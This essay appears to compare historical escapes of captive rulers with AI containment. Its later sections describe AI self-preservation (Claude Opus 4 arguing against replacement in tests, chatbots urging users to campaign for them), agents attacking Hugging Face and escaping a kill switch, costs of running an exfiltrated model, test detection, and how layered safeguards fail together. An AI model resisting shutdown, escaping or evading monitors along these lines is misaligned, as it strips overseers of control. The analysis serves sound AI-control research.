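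Mussolini had done nothing to bring about his rescue. Tatarelli and colleagues quote a letter to his sister in which he called himself three-quarters dead. In the early hours of the 12th, after hearing on German radio that Badoglio had promised to hand him to the Allies, he asked Faiola for a pistol and then cut his wrists, though not deeply. He was dismayed to learn that the gliders were German. Hitler had his own use for him and soon installed him as head of a client state in northern Italy, where he remained under German control and depended on German troops to stay in power.

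### Plots around Edward II

Edward II of England lost his throne in January 1327, after his wife Isabella and her ally Roger Mortimer invaded England and captured him. They ruled in the name of his fourteen-year-old son. Mortimer had himself escaped from the Tower of London in 1323. According to the constable, an insider had drugged the guards.

The new government first held Edward at Kenilworth Castle, in the English Midlands, and in April moved him to Berkeley Castle, near the Severn. Haines's *Sir Thomas Gurney of Englishcombe in the County of Somerset, Regicide?* gives fear of a rescue as one reason for the move. The Dunheveds, a family later implicated in an attempt to free him, had property near Kenilworth.

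Edward's supporters still tried to free him. The National Archives' *Thomas de Berkeley to John de Hotham, bishop of Ely chancellor* summarises a letter of 27 July in which Edward's keeper asked for a special commission to deal with people accused of trying to rescue him, and warned of a rising centred on Buckinghamshire. It is uncertain whether the raiders got Edward out of the castle for a time. His keepers seem to have moved him about. The chronicler Adam Murimuth wrote that Edward spent part of his captivity at Corfe Castle in Dorset, and Haines found payments for Edward's expenses in that county in the Berkeley accounts. In September Mortimer learned of another plot, in Wales. Edward died at Berkeley on the 21st, probably murdered.

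There is no good evidence that Edward organised any of this. A new government makes enemies, and they need a leader with a better claim to rule than they have. Rebels who fight for a lawful king can call themselves loyal, and if they win he can pardon and reward them. He doesn't need to know about their plots, so a captor can't prevent them just by stopping all his letters.

Plots to free Edward continued even after his death. In March 1330 the government executed his half-brother, the Earl of Kent, for planning to rescue him from Corfe, two and a half years after announcing that Edward was dead. *The Death of Edward II Revisited* (Dryburgh, King and Robinson, 2022) starts its account from this episode. A Latin chronicle quoted in *Execution of Edmund of Woodstock* describes how Kent came to believe Edward was alive. His informant hid in the porter's room by day, and at night entered the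 hall and saw a man he took for Edward dining in state. Kent then swore to free his brother, in front of people he should not have trusted. The chronicler considered the informant deceived. A few modern writers think Edward really was alive, but Haines finds no satisfactory source for it. Either way, Kent's belief that his brother was alive was enough to prompt the plot.

### The schemes to rescue Napoleon

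Napoleon had richer friends than Edward, but they had much farther to travel. His brother Joseph had reached the United States with a fortune that contemporaries put at 20 million francs. Ocampo (2009) argues in *The Emperor's Last Campaign* that hundreds and perhaps thousands of Napoleon's veterans emigrated to the Americas, where some formed a loose confederation with local adventurers and hoped to found a new empire. The library magazine CHOICE praised the research but suggested that he attributed "too much coherence" to such a mixed group. The criticism is fair, because the evidence for the schemes ranges from intercepted letters to fiction.

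In 1816 the British intercepted a letter to General Bertrand at Longwood that proposed a plan for Napoleon's escape. According to Selin, a boat disguised as an old cask, with its hull and sails painted the colour of the sea, would drift to the back of the island. Napoleon would slide down a cliff on a rope and make for the United States. The letter doesn't prove that anybody built the boat.

In the Brazilian scheme to free Napoleon, some of the men involved did reach Brazil. In March 1817 rebels in Pernambuco, in the north-east, rose against Portuguese rule and sent an envoy to the United States to buy arms. Chacon (2021), in *Repercussões da Revolução Brasileira de 1817 nos Estados Unidos e França*, recounts how the envoy also recruited four Bonapartists, among them a Colonel Latapie. By the time they landed, government troops had crushed the revolt, and the authorities arrested all four.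 The governor offered Latapie his freedom and a passage back if he would explain himself. Latapie said that they had meant to help the rebels win independence, then use the new state as a base for a larger force that would free Napoleon. A report of this reached Castlereagh. But Latapie had good reason to produce a story, because he had been offered his release in exchange for one. His confession shows that Bonapartists talked about a rescue, but it is weak evidence that they could have carried one out.

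Tom Johnson, an English-born smuggler of Irish parentage, did have a submarine. Dash found papers in Britain's National Archives showing that Johnson had worked on it for the government during the wars and demanded £100,000. Early in 1820 the navy sent a commission under Admiral Cockburn, who had taken Napoleon to St Helena in 1815, to value the boat. The navy then cut the price to £4,735. The design was for a 27-foot boat with a crew of two, who would sail it on the surface and row it underwater.

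Montholon wrote that a friend of O'Meara, Napoleon's former doctor, had spent five or six thousand louis (French gold coins) on a submarine rescue. Bonapartists therefore plausibly dealt with Johnson, though no surviving document shows that they funded his boat. A Thames boatman later recalled officers seizing the boat near London Bridge one November night and burning it.

In the well-known version of the story, from an 1835 book, Johnson has two steam-powered submarines, the larger 84 feet long, and lowers Napoleon, dressed as a coachman, down the cliff in a mechanical chair. The real Napoleon refused to consider disguises. A newspaper of the time attributed the book to a hack writer. Nothing in the archives resembles these vessels, and the story doesn't explain how they would cross thousands of miles of ocean. The evidence is weaker still for the tale that a double died in Napoleon's place.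 Selin traces the usual candidate, François-Eugène Robeaud, to a 1911 publication and finds no evidence that he existed.

| Scheme | Evidence | What stopped it or would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at sea by an American privateer, 1815 | Plausible | The British squadron, which reportedly sailed hundreds of miles off course to avoid it |
| Boat disguised as a cask, 1816 | Documented as a proposal | Censorship, then the cliffs and patrolling brigs |
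| Expedition by way of Brazil, 1817 | Travellers documented; their plan rests on one confession | Defeat of the revolt, then the squadron and shore batteries |
| Pick-up by a captain returning from the Indies, 1820 | Plausible; only Montholon describes it | Sentries at Longwood, then the cliffs and naval patrols |
| Johnson's rowed submarine, 1820 | Boat documented; purpose plausible | Officers on the Thames, then the Atlantic |
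| Steam submarines and a mechanical chair | Probably invented | The cliffs and sentries, had the vessels existed |

Only the letter about the cask can be shown to have encountered a safeguard that protected Longwood. The other schemes failed far from the island, or Napoleon rejected them, so they did not test its sentries and batteries.

The historian Rafe Blaufarb, whom Selin cites, suspects that Napoleon's supporters spread most of the rescue stories to frighten European governments and keep the opposition in France and Britain interested. That would explain why so few ships appeared despite all the talk. The cask letter may be an example, since it carried a postmark and anyone who posted a letter to Longwood should have expected the governor to open it. Latapie's party is harder to explain this way, since four men crossed an ocean and went to prison.

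Rumours took almost no effort to start, but the British could not safely ignore them, because on an island months from Europe they could not easily tell false reports from true ones. The rumours may also have harmed Napoleon. According to Quinn (2013), the novelist Walter Scott thought the escape schemes justified the restrictions on Napoleon.

### Whether the outside world mattered more than the walls

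In March 1815 the soldiers sent to stop Napoleon joined him. A second landing would have been much riskier. Louis XVIII's government had disbanded the army that rallied to Napoleon and was building a new one. A firing squad had shot Marshal Ney, the most famous officer to change sides, and foreign troops stayed in France until 1818. Many people still admired Napoleon, as his nephew's election in 1848 later showed, but a landing in 1820 would have needed the support of troops.

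Napoleon could have found refuge and some veterans in America. Chacon quotes him telling his brother Joseph in 1815 that he would soon gather the remains of his empire there. On St Helena, he came to expect that in America he would be either assassinated or forgotten.

Whether a detained ruler gets out arguably depends more on conditions outside the prison than on its walls. Go-Toba and Go-Daigo were both exiled to the Oki islands, with the same sea around them, but only Go-Daigo escaped, and he had a revolt to join on the mainland. The hotel where Mussolini was held was one of the most defensible prisons in Italy, yet it fell in ten minutes because the state that ran it was collapsing.

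Mary Stuart is the best counterexample to the idea that a prisoner with outside support will escape. She had supporters in England, France and Spain, but her English keepers held her for nearly nineteen years. Louis-Napoleon, by contrast, walked out of Ham when the government was secure and few people were waiting for him. Distance also determines which allies can help. The German gliders that reached Mussolini took off from an airfield near Rome, while Napoleon's allies were too far from St Helena to attempt such a quick rescue.

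One can think of a captive's chance of regaining power as the product of three chances: that somebody tries to free him, that the attempt works, and that he wins once he is out. If these are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, his overall chance is 20 per cent. Stronger walls that cut the second figure to 10 per cent reduce the total to 4 per cent, and so does a country hostile to him that cuts the third to 10 per cent. But people are also less likely to risk their lives for a ruler nobody will follow. If the country's hostility also reduces the chance of an attempt to 20 per cent, the total falls to 1 per cent. Strong walls discourage attempts too, but plotters still have a motive to free him and can wait until security weakens.

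The claim therefore seems right about Mussolini and Go-Daigo but overstated about Mary. Walls can keep out a small group of the prisoner's friends, but they mostly just delay an army, and the delay is useful only if someone is coming to help the guards.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An AI system's possible allies include users who are attached to it, thieves or governments that want its weights, companies willing to run it, and other AI instances. Users have provided the clearest public example of such help so far.

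On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Some users complained that the new model wrote worse, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. In late January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

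Supporters organised under the slogan "keep4o", and a petition collected roughly 20,000 signatures. Most wanted OpenAI to keep offering GPT-4o, and some asked the company to release the weights so that others could run the model. OpenAI pointed to newer models whose tone users could adjust, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule. The first protest probably worked because the change was sudden and many of the protesters were paying customers. By 2026 most customers had stopped using the model, and its remaining supporters had little leverage over OpenAI.

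No public evidence shows that GPT-4o planned the campaign or tried to recruit supporters for it. Some users posted pleas that the model had written about its own retirement, but a chatbot will usually write a plea if someone asks for one. In September 2025, Adele Lopez described more troubling behaviour on the forum LessWrong. In long conversations, chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had adopted the character of an awakened being. Some encouraged their users to campaign for AI rights, or to post text meant to bring out the same character in other models. Lopez's collection of cases cannot show how common the behaviour was, and the users may have steered the conversations there themselves.

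The attachment has a simpler explanation, which is that developers train chatbots partly on what users approve of, and people tend to approve of warmth and flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and said that its use of user feedback had contributed to the problem. A model can gain devoted supporters this way without any aim of its own, as Edward II gained rescuers. A developer could check whether a model was recruiting by measuring how often it brought up its own retirement with users who had not mentioned it, and comparing that rate with other models.

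### What an escaped system would need

GPT-4o's supporters wanted it kept in service but had no way to take it. A thief or a foreign government that copied a model's weights would give the model computers and protection, whether or not it had sought them. The thief or government would probably also confine the model for its own purposes, much as Hitler did with Mussolini. A company that rents out computers might host a stolen model without realising what it was. Other instances could supply a lot of labour, as some 700 of OpenAI's agents did in the attack of July 2026. But instances running on the developer's machines are of little help in a rescue, because the developer can switch them off along with the confined model.

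Wherever it went, a large model would need specialised computers. If it had a trillion weights of one byte each, its weights would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Storing them would take thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model would take a few more. Renting sixteen chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $350,000 a year. That is a lot for one person, but 3,000 supporters paying $10 a month would cover it. Money is therefore a weak barrier to running one copy, though running thousands of copies or training a better model would cost far more.

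An escaped model would also need people who have a reason to want it. If a freely available model is nearly as good, few people will take legal risks to run a stolen one. The most capable systems are likely to attract the most help because they offer what outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself and stay running without help. In April 2025 it found that the best models could manage many of the steps in simplified settings, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In December 2025 it reported that the success rate on its tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, but it still judged that models could not complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Agents in late 2026 are considerably more capable than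 the ones it tested.

A human ally could make up for much of what those models lacked. Someone with a passport and a bank account can pass an identity check, sign a lease and restart a machine that has crashed. Outside help would therefore make the most difference to a system that could almost manage on its own.

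## The terms offered to the captive

A captive who has a way out still has to decide whether to take it. Captors usually try to influence that decision by making escape harder, but they can also make staying more attractive.

Let *S* be the value to the captive of staying, *V* the value of a successful escape, *C* his loss if he tries and fails, and *p* his chance of success. An attempt is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. He tries to escape if that is more than *S*, which is the case when *p* is greater than (*S* + *C*)/(*V* + *C*).

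Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 10 and *C* is 5. If *S* is 2, he needs a chance of success above 7/15, or about 47 per cent. If his treatment gets worse and *S* falls to −2, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. A plan he would have rejected as reckless now looks sensible, even though the walls and guards haven't changed.

If *S* falls to −5, staying is as bad for the captive as being caught, so he will attempt an escape with any chance of success. The threat of punishment therefore deters a captive only if being caught would leave him worse off than staying.

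### The pension, the family and the rumours

The treaty that made Napoleon sovereign of Elba also promised him two million francs a year from the French government, but Louis XVIII paid him nothing. Campbell reported in December 1814 that Napoleon's troops and ships cost a million francs a year and that the island would bring in less than 400,000 (quoted in Selin, *How did Napoleon escape from Elba?*). Napoleon was short of money, so he dismissed servants, halved some salaries and stopped work on his country house. But he was not yet desperate. According to Selin, he had enough private money for at least another year and could have sent some of his soldiers home.

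Napoleon's wife, Marie-Louise, was the Austrian emperor's daughter, and she and their three-year-old son were in Vienna. He complained to Campbell that she had promised to write every day but no letters came. He compared his son to the children whom ancient conquerors paraded in their triumphs. He was convinced that the new governor of Corsica, an old royalist conspirator named Brulart, was there to have him killed.

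In October 1814 Talleyrand, by then the French foreign minister, wrote to Louis XVIII from the Congress of Vienna about "a very decided intention" of removing Napoleon from Elba. Talleyrand had suggested the Azores, Portuguese islands far out in the Atlantic, and Castlereagh seemed to think that Portugal might agree. Selin adds that people at the Congress informally mentioned St Helena, St Lucia and Trinidad. Some of this reached the newspapers. In January 1815 Napoleon told Campbell that he would resist removal by force.

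The rumours made staying on Elba less attractive and gave Napoleon a reason to leave soon, because escaping from the Azores would be far harder. If he tried to escape and failed, the Allies would probably send him somewhere remote, which he feared they would do anyway. He risked dying in the attempt, but otherwise he had less to lose than the Allies may have supposed.

### Castlereagh's answers

In the Commons debate of 20 April 1815, Abercrombie accused the Allies of breaking their treaty with Napoleon. The French excuse for not paying his pension was that it fell due annually and the first year was not yet over. Abercrombie thought the French should have been ashamed to use this argument while Napoleon was borrowing from bankers in Genoa.

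According to Hansard, Castlereagh replied that he had told the French government it needed to pay Napoleon's pension when he passed through Paris on his way home. Ponsonby, another opposition member, said this showed that ministers themselves thought France was not keeping the treaty. Bathurst answered for the government that Castlereagh had only spoken up for a man who might need the money. Britain had not guaranteed the pension, so Napoleon had no one to turn to if France did not pay.

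Castlereagh said that Marie-Louise lived in Vienna by her own choice. Ponsonby asked what in the treaty allowed anyone to keep Napoleon's son from him, and got no real answer.

Castlereagh also denied that the Congress had ever considered sending Napoleon to St Helena or St Lucia. One of his supporters blamed the story on a paragraph in an English newspaper. The denial may have been literally true, since Talleyrand's letter concerned a different island and the Congress adopted no plan. But it is hard to accept in full, because if Talleyrand reported him correctly, Castlereagh had at least discussed moving Napoleon elsewhere.

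Castlereagh's best argument was that Napoleon had not complained of any breach when he left Elba. Napoleon's first proclamations in France were about his right to the throne and the failings of the Bourbons. The claim that the treaty had been broken came later, in a long document by Caulaincourt, who had negotiated the treaty for him. Castlereagh suggested that Napoleon had picked up the idea from the debates that followed his return.

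### Whether the broken terms caused the escape

Napoleon's early silence about his unpaid pension proves little, because he was unlikely to begin with it when calling a nation to arms. Campbell's forecast of November 1814 is better evidence because he made it before the escape. He thought lack of money might drive Napoleon to do something desperate, but that with a secure home and income Napoleon would "pass the rest of his life there in tranquillity". After the escape, Campbell wrote that he had long considered Napoleon too restless to miss any chance of a war.

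Napoleon's own explanations also varied. On St Helena he said that his abdication had been "merely conditional, in my innermost thoughts", and that he had always expected the Bourbons to fail. This account made him look far-sighted, which is a reason to treat it with caution. In another account he gave three reasons for leaving Elba: the talk of removing him, the unfulfilled treaty and the mood in France.

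The news from France probably mattered a great deal. In mid-February 1815 a former official named Fleury de Chaboulon told Napoleon of a conspiracy to put the Duke of Orleans on the throne. Many of the French might have accepted Orleans, and Napoleon would then have lost his opportunity. According to Adolphe Thiers's nineteenth-century *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire*, he also wanted to sail while the winter nights were still long enough to help hide him. Waiting seemed likely to reduce both his chance of success and the value of succeeding.

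The broken terms probably hastened Napoleon's escape from Elba but were not enough to cause it. The threat of removal seems to have mattered more than the money, because it made waiting unsafe. If France had paid and the Allies had publicly promised to leave him on Elba, he might have stayed longer, but the king's unpopularity and the army's discontent would still have tempted him to return. His public justification, that the treaty had been breached, was mostly an excuse he adopted afterwards.

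Even so, the pension would have been a cheap precaution. After Waterloo the Allies made France pay an indemnity of 700 million francs, enough to fund the pension for 350 years.

### Abd el-Kader's promise

The French treated another captive worse, and he gave them less trouble. The emir Abd el-Kader had fought their conquest of Algeria for fifteen years when he surrendered in December 1847. General Lamoricière promised that he could go to Alexandria or Acre, in the eastern Mediterranean, and the king's son, who governed Algeria, confirmed the promise. But the government in Paris feared that he would come back and restart the war, so it held him at Toulon with his family and dozens of followers. The republic that replaced the monarchy two months later also kept him captive, at Pau and then in the château of Amboise, where more than twenty of his party died. French officials offered him a comfortable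 life in France if he would release them from the promise, but he refused.

In October 1852 Louis-Napoleon, who had been a prisoner himself, went to Amboise and told Abd el-Kader he was free. Abd el-Kader swore not to return to Algeria, accepted a French pension and settled in Ottoman territory, first in Bursa and later in Damascus. He kept his word for the remaining thirty years of his life. In 1860 he sheltered thousands of Christians during a massacre in Damascus, and in 1871 he condemned an Algerian revolt against the French.

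The French broke their 1847 promise to release Abd el-Kader because they expected him to break his own promise to stay out of Algeria, and they seem to have misjudged him. But the oath he swore in 1852 was easier to keep. By then the French controlled much more of Algeria, so he had less to gain by returning, and he had an income and a household to lose. Nobody knows whether he would have stayed away if they had let him go in 1847. His case does show that a captor who has cheated a prisoner can sometimes still make a lasting bargain with him.

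### When exile stops being safe

A ruler who is losing power may have to choose between fighting on and accepting an offer of exile. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares leaders who presided over atrocities with leaders who did not. The two groups used to go into exile at almost the same rate, but those who presided over atrocities are now about six times less likely to flee abroad, because a foreign refuge no longer guarantees that they will escape trial.

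*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) dates the change in rulers' willingness to go into exile to 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Idi Amin of Uganda had been willing to retire abroad, whereas Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Bashar al-Assad of Syria clung to power. Assad fled only in December 2024, when rebels were about to take his capital, and he went to Russia, which had little reason to hand him over.

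Charles Taylor's case gave later rulers reason to doubt that an offer of asylum would last. He resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 and went to live in Nigeria under its protection. Less than three years later Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the courts caused the change, because other things changed too. The Cold War ended, for example, and leaders lost the patrons it had brought them. But the explanation fits a guilty leader's incentives, since the threat of trial makes leaving quietly less attractive, so he will fight on at worse odds. The same threat may also discourage atrocities in the first place. Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs conflicts.

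### Why neither side can promise

The cases of Nigeria, France and Napoleon all illustrate what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a bargain to a fight but fail to agree because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break the deal.

Napoleon gave up his throne and army immediately in 1814, while the French were to pay him every year. Once he had gone, they could withhold the money without immediate consequences. He could likewise be trusted to keep his renunciation of the throne only while he had no chance of getting it back.

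A captor must offer more if the captive doubts that he will keep his word. Suppose the terms are worth 2 to the captive if the captor keeps them and −5 if he breaks them. If the captive thinks each is equally likely, staying is worth only −1.5 to him, and he will try to escape if his chance of success is above 23 per cent. To make staying worth 2 again, the captor would have to offer terms worth 9, almost as much as the 10 that the captive would gain by escaping. The captor might have to give up much less if he used a guarantor, paid in advance or placed money with a third party. A British guarantee of the pension would have been one such device.

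### Bargains with AI systems

Several writers have proposed offering AI systems something in return for staying within their limits. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, starts from the fact that an AI system is legally its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will switch it off or retrain it. A capable system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first.

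Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict between people and a strategically capable AI as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst, like a captive ruler for whom staying in custody is as bad as being caught escaping.

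One remedy would be to give the AI a legal right not to be switched off or given new goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this raises what the AI gets by obeying people who exploit it from nothing to 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But if people honoured the right so poorly that obeying was worth only 900, the AI would do better to fight. Salib and Goldstein also see no way for people to promise credibly to keep honouring the right as AI systems improve.

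Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power, and then make another bargain. If either side attacked, it would lose all future trade with the other. This would correct a weakness of the 1814 treaty, under which Napoleon gave up everything on the first day and had nothing left to bargain with. But the arrangement works only while each side has something the other wants and cannot take by force. They think human labour will keep some value for longer than many people expect, but acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they assumed.

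Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), focuses on offering deals to weaker schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers. These schemers have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining lasting control. They will soon be obsolete, and their successors may not share their goals. Because its alternatives are poor, such a system might accept a fairly modest offer. It could reveal its bad intentions, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

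Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* shows how much more people might have to offer a stronger system. Suppose they sincerely offer it half of all future resources. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they will follow through, and the AI halves the value again because it cannot trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5 per cent of the total to it. That is just enough to dissuade a system that wants as much as possible from attempting a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about promising so much, and it is hard to imagine who could make such an offer on everyone's behalf.

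### Anthropic's promises to retired models

One developer, Anthropic, has already made some modest promises. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic had gone further than any other laboratory.

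Safety was one reason for the terms. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, mostly by ethical means, but it behaved in worrying ways when the test left it no other option.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model Anthropic took through its full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying customers can still use the model. In its interviews, Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings", so the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect guide to a model's preferences, because the answers may depend on the setting and on whether the model trusts the company.

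Storing the weights is cheap and allows a model to be run again, but it may be a weak incentive. A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* pointed out that a system bent on finishing a task cannot finish it while in storage. The published commitment also makes no exception for a model that has misbehaved. If a model expects the same storage whether it cooperates or tries to escape and fails, the promise gives it no reason to cooperate. The promise may still help if, as the tests suggest, models behave badly mainly when they see no alternative. Deleting the weights of models that misbehave would create a stronger incentive, but it would also destroy evidence that researchers need.

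### The case against paying

Nobody knows what a given AI system wants, if it wants anything. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to a task instead of deceiving them about it, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid. But offering money had no more effect than offering the chance to take its objection to Fish.

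For some AI systems, a way to complain may be worth as much as a payment. Many of the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, and a way to report that might have done more to stop them than any amount of money.

A system may also not believe the offer. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations without telling them, so a real offer looks like another test. A developer could even obtain a confession, wipe the system's memory of the bargain and give it nothing in return. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that even an AI with money in a bank account should doubt the money's value, because it has no legal right to keep it.

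The same essay favours payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the system to check. According to Transformer, Finnveden and two colleagues also propose that companies attach a special mark to genuine offers and compensate models they have deceived in tests. But developers rely on staged temptations to find out how a system behaves, and each one makes the next honest offer harder to believe.

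The system could also take the payment, break the agreement and spend the money on computing power for a later attempt. Even a system that meant to keep its promise might fail to, because the instances running elsewhere next week are not the one that made it. Redwood Research suggests putting the terms in later prompts or training the model on documents about them, but says it is unclear how well this would work. It is safer to buy something that people can check immediately, such as proof that the system has been hiding its abilities.

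Payments could also teach AI systems to make threats. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of a company offering $5,000 for each proof of past scheming. A system might conclude that it should scheme, keep the records and sell them. More generally, paying dangerous systems and not harmless ones makes it profitable to look dangerous. The settlement of 1814 rewarded Napoleon for still having an army. A developer could pay only for misconduct that came before the offer, just as tax amnesties cover only past evasion, but a model that has read about one amnesty may expect another.

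## What carries over to AI control, and what does not

Guards, letters, allies and terms all have rough counterparts in AI control. But a program differs from a ruler in ways that affect every part of a containment regime. Some of these differences make containment harder, while others give the captor powers that no jailer ever had.

### What makes an AI harder to hold

An escaped ruler can be in only one place, and his captors can search for him. When a thief copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was, so the developer may see a system running normally and not know that another copy is running elsewhere. Recapture is also harder. Napoleon's surrender in 1815 ended the Allies' need to search for him, but a developer that finds a stolen copy can't be sure there are no others. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the laboratory's plan for severe risks, treats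 protection against theft as also protecting against a model that copies itself out. It recommends exceptional protection for any model that could fully automate the work of a Google AI research team, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt this standard.

Copies can also work side by side, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about one every twelve seconds, which is fast for a human intruder but far slower than Vinge's imagined captive, who thinks a million times faster than his keepers. OpenAI then took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and this delay mattered more than the agents' speed.

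Napoleon's detention on St Helena ended with his death after five and a half years, but stored weights last for as long as somebody keeps them. In practice developers soon replace their leading models, and the main difficulty is containing the replacements. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, warning that agents will be "much more capable in six months" and will look for holes in whatever developers have built. Lowe guarded the same man throughout, whereas developers have to contain each new model with safeguards built for a less capable one.

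The largest difference is probably that developers put the AI systems they contain to work. On St Helena, Napoleon spent his time reading, dictating and quarrelling with the governor, Hudson Lowe, who never asked him to train new guards or write the reports that went to London. An AI system is worth little to its developer without access to code, computers and confidential data. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, considers systems that AI developers rely on heavily for their own work. Such a system might influence how its successors learn, or tamper with the evidence about whether it is safe.

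### What a captor can do to a program

A developer can stop a model completely, whereas the British had to fix their arrangements for holding Napoleon on St Helena while he was awake and watching through his spyglass. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

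Pausing works well on machines the developer controls, once somebody decides to do it. It does not stop a stolen copy, and OpenAI paused after the break-in. A stop command can also fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch did not work when another model got past its restrictions that September.

Developers can also put a model in the same invented situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, whereas Walsingham could hardly have used the beer-barrel trick on Mary Stuart twice. But models are learning to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard against sabotage but won't guarantee it, because its systems may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". As models get better at recognising tests, good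 behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence, though misbehaviour is still good evidence because a model has little reason to fake it.

No jailer could look inside a prisoner's head, but AI developers can partly see inside a model. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (word fragment) it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The detectors find only the patterns they have been prepared to find, and nobody can yet read a model's plans from its internal activity the way Phelippes read Mary's letters.

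Retraining has even less precedent. The French held Abd el-Kader for almost five years without changing what he wanted, and eventually had to bargain with him. A developer can change a model's tendencies directly, and OpenAI said in August that it was applying its methods for this at more stages of training. But training may also create the problem, as OpenAI thinks it did with its agents' unauthorised messages. METR, the evaluation group that employs Cotra, wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder explains that one way to do this is to repeat the training without part of the data and see what changes.

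The power to deny agents memory has proved the weakest of these powers. A new instance knows nothing about last week's failed attempt unless it finds a record. In July OpenAI's agents left such records for one another on their message board. To keep agents ignorant, a developer has to find every place where they could leave a note. It also has to give up some long projects, because these depend on agents keeping notes.

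### Layers and repeated attempts

Since none of these powers is reliable alone, developers combine them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they are adopting "defence-in-depth", using several safeguards so that the failure of one does limited damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates this with the usual image of stacked Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another.

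Suppose a system must get past three safeguards that fail with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats all three, raises the chance of escape to 1 − (0.98 × 0.998), or about 2.2 per cent, which is about eleven times as high.

If *n* independent attempts each succeed with chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

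| Attempts | Three independent safeguards | With a 2 per cent common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 10% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

A fourth safeguard that fails a tenth of the time would reduce the 2.2 per cent only to about 2.0, while halving the chance of a common-cause failure would reduce it to 1.2. A captor with several safeguards should therefore usually look for ways they could fail together before adding another.

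On St Helena, the obvious common cause of failure was a mutiny, the only escape route Lowe took seriously before he sailed. The sentries, the escorts and the camp beside Longwood all depended on the same garrison, so a mutiny could have removed all of them in one night. The ships had their own crews and answered to an admiral, so the British had roughly two independent layers, the army and the navy, however many sentries Lowe posted.

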